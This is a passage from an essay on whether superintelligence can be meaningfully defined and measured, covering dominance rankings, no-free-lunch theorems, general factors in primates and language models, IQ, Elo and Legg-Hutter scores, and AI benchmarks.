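Under Model X, mathematics counts for 60 percent and the other two for 20 percent each. Nora scores 5.4 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 6.8, and Piet scores 3.0 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 5.6. Under Model Y, mathematics counts for 20 percent and the other two for 40 percent each, so Nora scores 4.6 and Piet scores 6.2. Nora is more intelligent under Model X and Piet is under Model Y, though their abilities haven't changed. A university might prefer the first model and a construction firm the second, and neither would be wrong.

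Giving every domain the same weight doesn't solve the problem, because whoever lists the domains still chooses the weights, even if unintentionally. With three equal domains, Piet wins by 6.0 to 5.3. But someone might reasonably split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics. If Nora gets 9 in each and Piet gets 5, there are now five equal domains and Nora wins by 6.8 to 5.6, exactly as she did under Model X.

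Ranking people on one scale is less of a problem than ranking different kinds of minds, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This is why IQ scores are useful. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a language model can beat the average person on an IQ test without having the other abilities that people with such a score usually have.

### A mind that is ahead on everything

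Vera gets 10 in mathematics, 8 in persuasion and 9 in engineering, which puts her ahead of Piet by 5, 2 and 2 marks. If the weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, her lead over him is 5*a* + 2*b* + 2*c*, which is positive whenever the weights are. She beats Nora for the same reason. Model X and Model Y put Nora and Piet in different orders, but both put Vera first, as does any other formula in which doing better at something always raises the score. This relation is called *dominance*, and it lets us rank some pairs of minds without deciding which abilities matter most.

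Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires something close to dominance, since the machine must greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote this definition, but their point about weights doesn't count against it, because we can check whether a machine meets it without adding up the machine's abilities across domains.

The word "virtually" allows exceptions, and an exception can change the ranking. Suppose Vera gets only 6 for engineering, one mark below Piet. Her lead is then 5*a* + 2*b* − *c*, so Piet can come out ahead if engineering counts for enough. If mathematics and persuasion have equal weight, engineering has to make up more than about 78 percent of the total. With fifty domains and a wide lead in all but two of them, only very strange weights would reverse the order. A formula that failed anyone with one terrible mark might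 also reverse it, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention formulas that punish incompetence at important tasks. But the candidate ranked higher by such a formula would still lose to the failed candidate at nearly everything.

Kelly's own essay lists a couple of dozen kinds of mind that would be superior to ours in some way, and the first is "a mind like a human mind, just faster in answering". That mind could do whatever a person can do, and would do better whenever there was a deadline, so it seems meaningful to call it smarter than a human mind.

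Dominance can rank one mind above another, but it doesn't show how far apart they are, so whether one is "vastly more intelligent" depends on the size of its lead in each domain. In chess, Elo ratings measure a player's lead and predict how often one player will beat another. Persuasion and engineering have no measure as good, although a lead can be obvious without a scale.

Critics who accept all this can still say that no machine will ever dominate us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that a machine with superhuman strengths and some serious weaknesses is much more likely than one that beats us at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as the machine's design differs from ours. This forecast about which minds will exist could be right, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the comparison is meaningless. Some people who share the forecast support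 it with a theorem.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average.

Suppose a machine prints three letters, each H or T, and you have to guess the third after seeing the first two. Two of the eight possible strings begin with HH, and one of those ends in H while the other ends in T. If all eight strings are equally likely, guessing H after HH is right half the time, and so is guessing T. The same is true of the other three beginnings, so "guess whatever came last" and "guess the opposite of whatever came last" both score 50 percent. Any rule loses on some strings what it gains on others, however long the strings are.

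Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, draws some odd consequences from this. Averaged over all possible problems, a scientist who tries several methods on data she already has and adopts the one that predicts worst does as well as a scientist who adopts the one that predicts best. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a walker looking for the lowest point does as well by always going uphill as by always going downhill.

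Hoel used the no free lunch theorem to argue against superintelligence in a 2017 essay, later republished on The Intrinsic Perspective. He admits that the theorem covers every possible world without regard to how likely each one is, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle" that he thinks applies to evolution and engineering as well as to learning. He imagines a superorganism fitter in every environment than its current inhabitants. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, divide faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He argues that we can define such a creature but nobody could construct it, because adapting to one environment makes an organism less fit in others.

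Hoel thinks minds work the same way. No single brain or network will play perfect Go, bluff at poker, tell a funny story, factor huge numbers and plan world domination. A machine fairly good at all these tasks would lose to specialists in each. He expects something like the "tangled bank" at the end of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, with many kinds of intelligence living side by side and none of them on top.

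Hoel says that a superintelligence is definable but not possible, so he isn't claiming that the idea is incoherent. "Perfect" is also a higher standard than Bostrom's. A superintelligence has to play poker better than people, but it could do that and still be far from perfect.

### Worlds without patterns

The no free lunch theorem depends on treating every possible problem as equally likely, and nearly all possible problems have no pattern in them. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of letters is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million H's in a row, but printing a typical jumble of H's and T's takes a program about as long as the jumble itself. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the share of strings that any program can shorten by *k* letters or more is at most 2^(1−*k*).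 For 20 letters, that is fewer than one string in 500,000.

Anyone who treats all strings as equally likely is therefore assuming a world in which you can almost never learn anything about the future from the past. In that world, someone who has seen a coin land heads a thousand times in a row should still give tails a probability of one half on the next toss. Yudkowsky makes this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers an essay by the software engineer François Chollet, who had cited the theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

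If the no free lunch theorem ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out people being smarter than lizards. Averaged over every possible world, people do no better than lizards, and neither does better than random guessing. But as a reader of Hoel's essay objected, the theorem hasn't stopped people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, so the argument can't be right about the world we live in.

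*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition under which the theorem holds for a finite set of equally likely problems. All methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the answers to any problem in the set always gives a problem that is also in the set. For a map of hills, this would mean that if you cut the map into tiny squares and rearranged them at random, the result would be just as likely as the original. Real hills have slopes, so going downhill is a good way to look for a valley. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

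Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to show what it could mean for one mind to be more general than another. The narrowest predictor always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal for one bent coin. A more general one uses Laplace's rule, under which the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails is (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. After a couple of hundred tosses of the bent coin, it does about as well as the narrow predictor, and it can also learn the odds of any other coin. But if the tosses run HTTHTTHTT, it learns only that heads come up a third of the time, while a person soon sees the pattern and can predict the next toss.

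Each of these predictors does well in more worlds than the one before, and none needs to do much worse than guessing in a world of fair coin flips. Such an ordering is enough to make sense of "more general", as long as we mean more general in worlds that have patterns.

Wolpert agrees that the theorem doesn't mean all problems are equally likely. He calls that assumption a tool for proving other things. But he warns that pointing out that the real world is different doesn't tell us which method to use. To choose one, someone has to show that it suits the world's actual patterns.

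Goldblum and colleagues offer some evidence that one method can suit many kinds of problem. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, rearranged them as pictures, and fed them to neural networks designed to recognise images. Although the tables had no picture-like structure, the networks fitted the true labels better than random labels, and the researchers could prove bounds on the networks' errors that were much better than chance. This suggests that data from unrelated fields share a bias towards simplicity, and that a learner with the same bias can use it in all of them, though it doesn't show that an image network is the best tool for predicting airline delays.

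They also found that a program that tries many methods on the available data and keeps the best one loses little by having so many to choose from. This weakens Hoel's argument that specialists always beat generalists, because a generalist can contain the specialists and use the right one. In a note added to his essay, Hoel accepts that single systems now do very well across many tasks without the switching between modules he had described, and expects human-level general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks a true superintelligence is impossible.

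His best remaining argument is about trade-offs. Any mind has limited time and memory, so at some point it can improve at one thing only by getting worse at another. The reader who mentioned lizards replied that people may be nowhere near that point, so a machine could be better than us at everything before it faced such trade-offs.

### Whether people are general

The usual picture of a machine surpassing us by becoming ever more general looks wrong if human intelligence is itself narrowly specialised. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued on a podcast in December 2025 that it is. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that the phrase only means human-level intelligence, and that our apparent generality is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't hold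 enough positions in memory.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well at every computable task. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, citing the no free lunch theorem. By "general" he meant that a brain, given enough time, memory and data, could in principle learn anything computable. He added that people invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

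LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if brains could learn anything given unlimited time and memory, their actual limits mean they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of sorting those sets into two piles, a number with 309 digits. Nobody could learn more than a vanishing fraction of these sortings. LeCun is right that people aren't universal, but Hassabis is right that this is a strange thing to hold against them, because almost none of the sortings follows any rule, so there is nothing in them to learn except a list.

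Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since he is the best human player but far worse than programs that aren't particularly difficult to write. This is more a warning than a reassurance, because the best people at engineering or persuasion may also be far from the limit, and a machine could then pass them without being anywhere near perfect.

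Their argument for specialisation is that a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks, because each would get almost none. They say an AI that folds both proteins and laundry probably won't beat a protein specialist at proteins. That may well be true, but a superintelligence only has to beat people, not the best specialised software, and only in the domains that interest us, which are finite in number. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A data centre drawing 100 million watts could divide them among a thousand domains and still have 5,000 brains' worth of power for each, which leaves a wide margin even if chips do much less thinking per watt than brains.

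Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim instead for AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". Once it had adapted, such an AI would come very close to meeting Bostrom's definition. But Goldfeder's group expects its abilities to come from many specialised parts, and perhaps separate systems, so there might be no single mind to call superintelligent. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says it matters little whether we are dealing with one agent or a hundred if, from outside, they behave like something pursuing a goal.

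LeCun also expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", according to a quotation in the Alignment Forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*. One participant there calls his objection to "general" purely terminological. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence* also reports that he hates the term but thinks human-level machines are possible. His reasons for not fearing such machines are separate from this objection. For instance, he argues that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.

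### Ranking the primates

Researchers can test Kelly's picture on animals by giving several species the same tasks and seeing whether the same species keep doing best. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, did this with decades of published experiments on non-human primates. They compared 24 genera (groups of closely related species) on 30 procedures covering nine kinds of problem.

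In one experiment, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques had to get a piece of food off a bent wire, sometimes by pushing the food away first. The wires came in 40 shapes, and the chimpanzees did better on every type. In another kind of problem, the animal saw several strings, often crossed, and had to pull the one tied to the food.

Deaner and colleagues combined studies only if their procedures were nearly identical, and left out tasks that offered no reward, since an animal might fail those out of boredom. They then ranked the genera on each procedure and used a statistical model to test whether some genera were especially good at one kind of problem or better at problems in general. No genus was especially good at one kind, but the genera differed in overall performance, and the great apes were significantly ahead of the other groups.

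Some monkeys rank among the apes, though. Dienekes (2006), in *Apes are smarter than monkeys*, lists the top five genera from the paper as orangutans, chimpanzees, spider monkeys, gorillas and langurs. The langurs, which are also monkeys, rank that high because of a single procedure, on which they came first.

Individual tasks can also reverse the order. On one string-pulling test of ten genera, gorillas came fourth and baboons last. On one test of *delayed response*, in which an animal must remember where food is after a delay, baboons came second out of twelve and gorillas tied for eighth, also behind macaques. Some of these reversals are probably luck because each study tested so few animals, which is a good reason to look at 30 procedures rather than one.

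Most later work has supported this. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G* (Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis, 2014) reports that the great majority of studies that looked for a general factor of intelligence within and among groups of primates found one. Other researchers have found signs of it in rodents, ravens, pigeons, cats and dogs. In primates, social skill and skill in dealing with the environment also seem to be correlated, although some researchers had thought they were independent.

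This is evidence against the strongest form of Kelly's claim, but it comes from a favourable case. Deaner and colleagues picked primates partly because most of them see well, use their hands and have few known specialised abilities. They also left out kinds of problem on which nobody had found differences between species. Leaving those out would exaggerate how much the genera differ, though it wouldn't by itself make the same genera repeatedly do best. A survey that included bats and their sonar would have much messier results, and Deaner and colleagues themselves call ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale "flawed". They claim only that some animals are better than others across a wide variety of problems.

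Bats are better than people at sonar, and chimpanzees that played matching pennies came closer to the ideal frequencies of play than people did. But people built the touch screens used in the experiment and decided when the chimpanzees would be fed. Animals can beat a species on several tests and still have no chance against it in a conflict, and people might be in that position with a machine.

### Failing at easy things

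Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind *familiar* to the extent that it thinks like us and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest intelligence we have encountered. They take the idea partly from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant systems" for AI that is superhuman at some things and worse than an ordinary adult at others. A language model that writes fluently but struggles to count is the kind of example she has in mind.

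Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, make mistakes that seem strange to people. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that no person sees any difference, and the classifier will give it a completely wrong label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people can't see. This counts against critics who took the mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. People also make mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that we lack general intelligence.

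They conclude that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious to us, and that such failures alone don't show a lack of outstanding general intelligence. A single absurd mistake would be good evidence of low intelligence if intelligence were one quantity, but if it is many abilities, the mistake is evidence about only one of them. Likewise, a brilliant result on an IQ test doesn't show that a system is good at anything else.

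This gives people some hope of outsmarting a superintelligence, because a strange mind may well have blind spots, as Go programs do. That possibility casts doubt on Yudkowsky's assumption that a far more capable machine would already have noticed any flaw that we could see. But a machine's weakness in one area, such as counting, wouldn't protect people from its abilities in another, such as emptying bank accounts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that the stranger an intelligence is, the more easily we can miss what it is doing. We might notice its weaknesses first, because they look so silly, and its strengths much later.

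## What measures of intelligence can and cannot compare

Saying how far one mind is ahead of another requires a measurement, even when it is ahead at everything. Hoel imagined a machine 100 times smarter than a person, and people on every side of the dispute use similar phrases. Psychologists and computer scientists have devised several measures of intelligence. All of them can rank some minds, but very few give "100 times smarter" a meaning.

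### Three kinds of scale

An *ordinal* scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which others. Topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10. Mike Brock points out in his essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Notes from the Circus) that corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

On an *interval* scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, since the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

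A *ratio* scale has equal steps and a true zero, like length, weight or temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Measured in kelvins, 20 degrees Celsius is about 3.5 percent hotter than 10. Saying that one mind is "a hundred times smarter" than another requires measuring intelligence on a ratio scale.

Brock borrows a test for real quantities from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that larger amounts of a quantity must consist of smaller ones. Length passes this test because two one-metre planks laid end to end are as long as a two-metre plank. Nobody knows an equivalent way to combine two minds. Two people with an IQ of 100 may solve a puzzle faster than one would, but they don't add up to a person with an IQ of 200. Michell objected that psychologists had assigned numbers to intelligence without first checking that it is additive like length.

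Ranking people by ability is still useful, even if the ranking doesn't show how much better one person is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, says that if he scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test and you score 4, he is probably better at maths than you. But it would be absurd to conclude that he is 50 percent better.

### How high IQ can go

A modern IQ score is based on how a person ranks against others. The publisher gives the test to a sample of a few thousand people, ranks the results, and fits the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 115 is higher than about 84 percent of people's scores, and 130 is higher than about 98 percent.

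The rank order of IQ scores is informative, since people with higher scores tend to do better at school and at work, and to die less often in accidents. But the spacing between scores comes from the bell curve, which is a convention, and nobody has shown that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. The zero is also a convention. Lewis notes that publishers could just as well have set the average at 0, which would make anyone above average "infinitely" smarter than the average person.

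The curve also limits how high scores can go. One person in eight billion, roughly the world's population, is 6.33 standard deviations above the average. So if everyone alive took a perfectly accurate test, the highest IQ would be about 100 + 6.33 × 15, or 195. Real tests become unreliable well below that, because they are calibrated on a few thousand people, who almost never include someone that rare.

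The forum discussion *it's not even clear what it would mean to be a 300-IQ human* calculates that someone with an IQ of 300 would be smarter than all but about one in 10⁴⁰ people. For an IQ of 10,000, the same arithmetic gives one person in a number with more than 94,000 digits. The formula still produces an answer, but no population is large enough for anyone to hold that rank. So a prediction that an AI will have an IQ of 10,000 is not a definite claim about its intelligence.

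An older definition of IQ was a child's mental age divided by their actual age, times 100, so a six-year-old who scored like an average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. On that definition, a six-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have to score like an average 600-year-old, and there are no 600-year-olds to compare with.

*what ai scores while we can still keep score*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, uses the rarity of human achievements to give AI a "Math IQ". About 7,000 Americans a year qualify for a well-known invitational maths exam, out of roughly 4.1 million people born in the same year. That is one in 600, or an IQ of 144. An American gets a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad about once every two years, which corresponds to an IQ of 177. Because AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026, the post gives them a Math IQ of at least 177.

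This is a reasonable way to describe how unusual the performance is, but it exaggerates how unusual the ability is, because most teenagers never enter such competitions and some of them would have done well. The method also stops working for achievements no human has matched, where it would be most interesting. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. No person had done this, and a frequency of zero in eight billion doesn't correspond to any IQ on the bell curve.

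### One factor in people, and one in AI models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman tried to explain why children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He inferred a *general factor*, now usually written *g*, that contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers have found the same correlation between tests ever since.

These correlations don't prove that people have varying amounts of one thing. Brock cites a 2006 paper by Han van der Maas and colleagues, who showed that the same correlations would appear if separate abilities helped each other grow. A child who learns to read early picks up more vocabulary, which makes arithmetic problems easier to understand. The child ends up good at all three without having a large amount of one underlying ability.

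Several recent studies have looked for a general factor in AI models, and most found one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between scores on different tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. However, three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than a single one did. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73, and a single factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 models on ten tests and attributed 75 percent of the variation to one factor.

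The highest figure comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which found that a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five tests. But it also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult academic knowledge. The researchers had scores on both tests for only a few models, so that correlation could easily change. Still, it suggests that the size of the general factor depends a good deal on which tests researchers include.

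Differences in the models' age and size can also explain much of this. If you measured the shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic of every pupil in a school for ages five to fifteen, all three would rise together because the pupils differ in age. AI models likewise differ in when developers built them and how much computing power they used, and newer, larger models tend to do better on most tests. A factor that mostly reflects age and size is real, but it gives little evidence about whether being good at one kind of thinking makes a model good at another.

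Lewis adds that each factor exists only within its own group. Human brains are much like one another, and so are language models, so people line up fairly well along one axis and models along another. He expects that both patterns would be much weaker if models took IQ tests and people took AI tests. A bat scientist, he suggests, would report that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar. We can therefore use the general factor in people to judge that one person is probably abler than another, and the one in models to do the same for models, but we can't use either to measure how far a superintelligence would be from a person.

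### Elo ratings

Chess players use a measure that predicts something definite. If one player's Elo rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. The organisers work the formula in reverse to set the ratings, raising a player's number after a better result than it predicted and lowering it after a worse one.

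| Rating lead | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

For a lead of 800 points, −*d*/400 is −2, and 10⁻² is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the weaker player should expect to score about one point, perhaps from two draws.

"A hundred times better" has a meaning here, because a player with an 800-point rating lead scores 100 points for every one the opponent scores. Each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten. The ratings have no true zero, since adding 1,000 to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same. A player rated 2,800 therefore isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. But the ratio of points scored is on a ratio scale. Lewis credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing this out to him.

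The ratings apply only to one game and one pool of opponents. If two chess clubs never play anyone outside, each can have a champion rated 2,400, and nobody can tell which is stronger without a match between them. Ratings in different games aren't comparable either, because games differ in how reliably the better player wins. Poker involves more luck than chess, so the same difference in skill produces a smaller rating gap. In tic-tac-toe, no player can be rated far above a careful ten-year-old, who can always draw.

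The formula also assumes that each player's strength is a single number, so it can't describe a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, as has happened with Go programs.

Even in chess, winning more isn't quite the same as being better. The best engines never lose to a person, so the ratio of their points to the person's is enormous. Lewis thinks we might still hesitate to call the engines millions of times better at chess. They find moves that no human would, but they win mostly because the human eventually makes a clear mistake and they don't. Two such engines draw almost every game from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from lopsided positions to find out which is stronger.

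The numbers are less meaningful outside games, as Lewis's maths test shows. If each question counts as an opponent, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 has odds of 3 to 2 of winning, and a pupil who gets 4 out of 10 has odds of 2 to 3. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 9/4, so the better pupil is 2.25 times as strong by Elo's reasoning, but 1.5 times as strong by marks. Both calculations are correct, but they describe how well the two pupils answer these questions, not how much more mathematics one of them knows.

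An Elo rating would be nearly ideal for the dispute about outsmarting because it would directly measure success in conflict. But getting one would require people and a superintelligence to play many games of open-ended conflict against each other, and a side that expected to lose would avoid playing.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter avoided depending on opponents or on human test-takers. They proposed that an agent's intelligence is

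Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*,

added up over every environment that a computer could simulate. *V* is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−*K*) makes simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

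The score has a true zero, for an agent that never earns any reward, so in principle one agent can be "twice as intelligent" as another. The score also cannot exceed 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1. By this measure, no agent can be more than 50 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.02.

Nobody can compute the score because it depends on *K*, the Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can work out in every case. Suppose one could. You could then write a short program, perhaps only a few thousand bits long, that goes through all possible strings of letters in order and prints the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so a program that works out *K* for every string cannot exist. Researchers can only set an upper limit on a string's complexity by finding a program that prints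 it, and a shorter one may exist.

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for something that takes a million bits to describe. But the Legg-Hutter score gives most of its weight to environments with very short programs, where a few bits make a large difference.

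A programming language could be contrived so that the one-bit program "1" simulates a world that gives the full reward to an agent that never acts and no reward to an agent that ever does. The program for any other world is its usual program with ten zeros in front. The first world then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. An agent that never acts, such as a rock, scores at least 0.5, while any agent that ever acts, including the most intelligent one possible, scores less than 0.001.

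Hutter himself published a result of this kind in 2015 with the computer scientist Jan Leike. They showed that changing the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run, can put any agent that a real computer could run close to the top of the scale. It can also put even AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, close to the bottom. Brock quotes their conclusion that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

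Nobody would choose such a silly language, and the languages people do use would probably rank many agents the same way. But whoever picks the language still decides which worlds count as simple, and the scores depend on that choice. One agent is sure to score at least as high as another in every language only if it dominates the other, meaning that it earns at least as much in every environment.

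*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with Genewein and others, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", the theory's perfect agent. The theory makes this endpoint clear but doesn't provide a way to measure how far along the continuum a particular machine is.

### Learning quickly, and whether there is a ceiling

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rejects skill as a measure of intelligence. A developer can give a program almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so the skill may reflect the developer more than the program. Chollet instead proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it has had.

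If Sanne needs 20 practice games to reach a certain standard at a new card game and Joris needs 200, Sanne learns ten times as efficiently. This is a proper ratio because games can be counted and the standard is the same for both players, but it applies only to that game and that standard. To say that Sanne is ten times as efficient in general, someone would have to choose the tasks and decide how to combine them, which raises the weighting problem again.

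By this measure, people are still far ahead of AI. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, between birth and adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. The comparison is rough because it leaves out what a child sees and touches, and whatever evolution built into the child's brain. The models also learn things that no 18-year-old knows. Still, a system can evidently be superhuman at many tasks while needing far more data than a child to learn.

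In March 2026, Chollet argued in a series of posts on X that intelligence in his sense is a conversion ratio with an upper limit. He says people wrongly imagine it as unbounded, like height, when they talk of a future AI with an IQ of 10,000. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder", which leaves little to gain once the ball is nearly round. The economist Noah Smith reproduces the posts in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*.

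Simple cases do have a limit of this kind. If you toss a bent coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads, you will typically be off by about five percentage points. A superintelligence that saw the same tosses, and knew nothing else about the coin, could do no better. Smith thinks many everyday judgments may be similar. Talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but he would give you about the same advice on lunch as any other bright person. Smith also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI will never forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error.

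If Chollet is right, nothing could be 100 times as intelligent as a person. If a learner is at half the maximum efficiency, for example, no other learner can be more than twice as efficient. But he doesn't show how close people are to the maximum. He says only that smart people aren't quite there, and that machines will mostly have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of those from tools.

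In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell replies that a learner can only be close to optimal for a particular class of problems. Evolution made us good at problems with a handful of interacting parts, such as who in the tribe is angry with whom, but we may be far from optimal at kinds of problems that evolution never tested us on. He also thinks that notebooks don't make up for a small working memory. You can write down 500 variables, but you still have to think about them roughly seven at a time, so you will miss a pattern that involves all of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on how all its parts affect each other, and biologists with supercomputers had failed for decades to find a general way to predict it.

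AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the claim that tools remove most of the gap, though a defender of Chollet could say that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people made and use. It is a weaker counterexample to the claim about efficiency. AlphaFold learned from a very large collection of proteins whose shapes biologists had already worked out, so Chollet could accept that it outperforms every biologist but deny that it learns more efficiently than one.

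A small advantage can decide a conflict if the side that has it can use it often enough. Suppose one player has a 55 percent chance of winning each game against another. Over 100 games, that player has about an 82 percent chance of winning more than half. Over 1,000 games, the chance is more than 99.9 percent.

### Indices of AI ability

AI researchers mostly measure models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but it isn't halfway to replacing mathematicians. A new model that solves 60 more problems than the last one may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one trick that works on 60 similar problems.

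It can even be unclear which of two models is more intelligent. Lizka describes one model that solves about 40 percent of ordinary problems and 20 percent of the hardest, and another that solves 60 percent of the ordinary problems but 5 percent of the hardest. Two versions of Google's Gemini 3 seemed to differ in this way.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is a measure of how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The model's predicted score is

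σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27 percent, so the two models are 3 units apart. Epoch has scores for about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, with many gaps, and looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that fit them best. Modern IQ tests use much the same mathematics, and with equal slopes it is essentially the Elo formula, with the benchmark as the opponent.

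The unit and zero of Epoch's capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a capability of 2.7, then changed the scale, and by August 2026 the figure was 150, according to Lewis. A capability of 165 therefore doesn't mean a model is 10 percent smarter than GPT-5. The spacing between models also depends on the S-shaped curve Epoch fits to the benchmark scores. Lewis points out that curves of other shapes would fit about as well and space the models differently.

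Lewis considers this a minor problem, since the general picture would look much the same. He worries more that benchmark designers choose questions that separate the models of their own time. The index appears to show progress speeding up in 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason step by step and designers produced a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from the tests, although he says the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

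The index also cannot measure the capability of a model that answers every question correctly. The S-shaped curve reaches 100 percent only at infinity, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability unless Epoch added an assumption to limit the estimate. Measuring such a model requires harder questions whose answers somebody can check.

### How long a task takes

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures models' abilities in units of time. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A task's length is the time it takes people, and the model's *time horizon* is the length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success.

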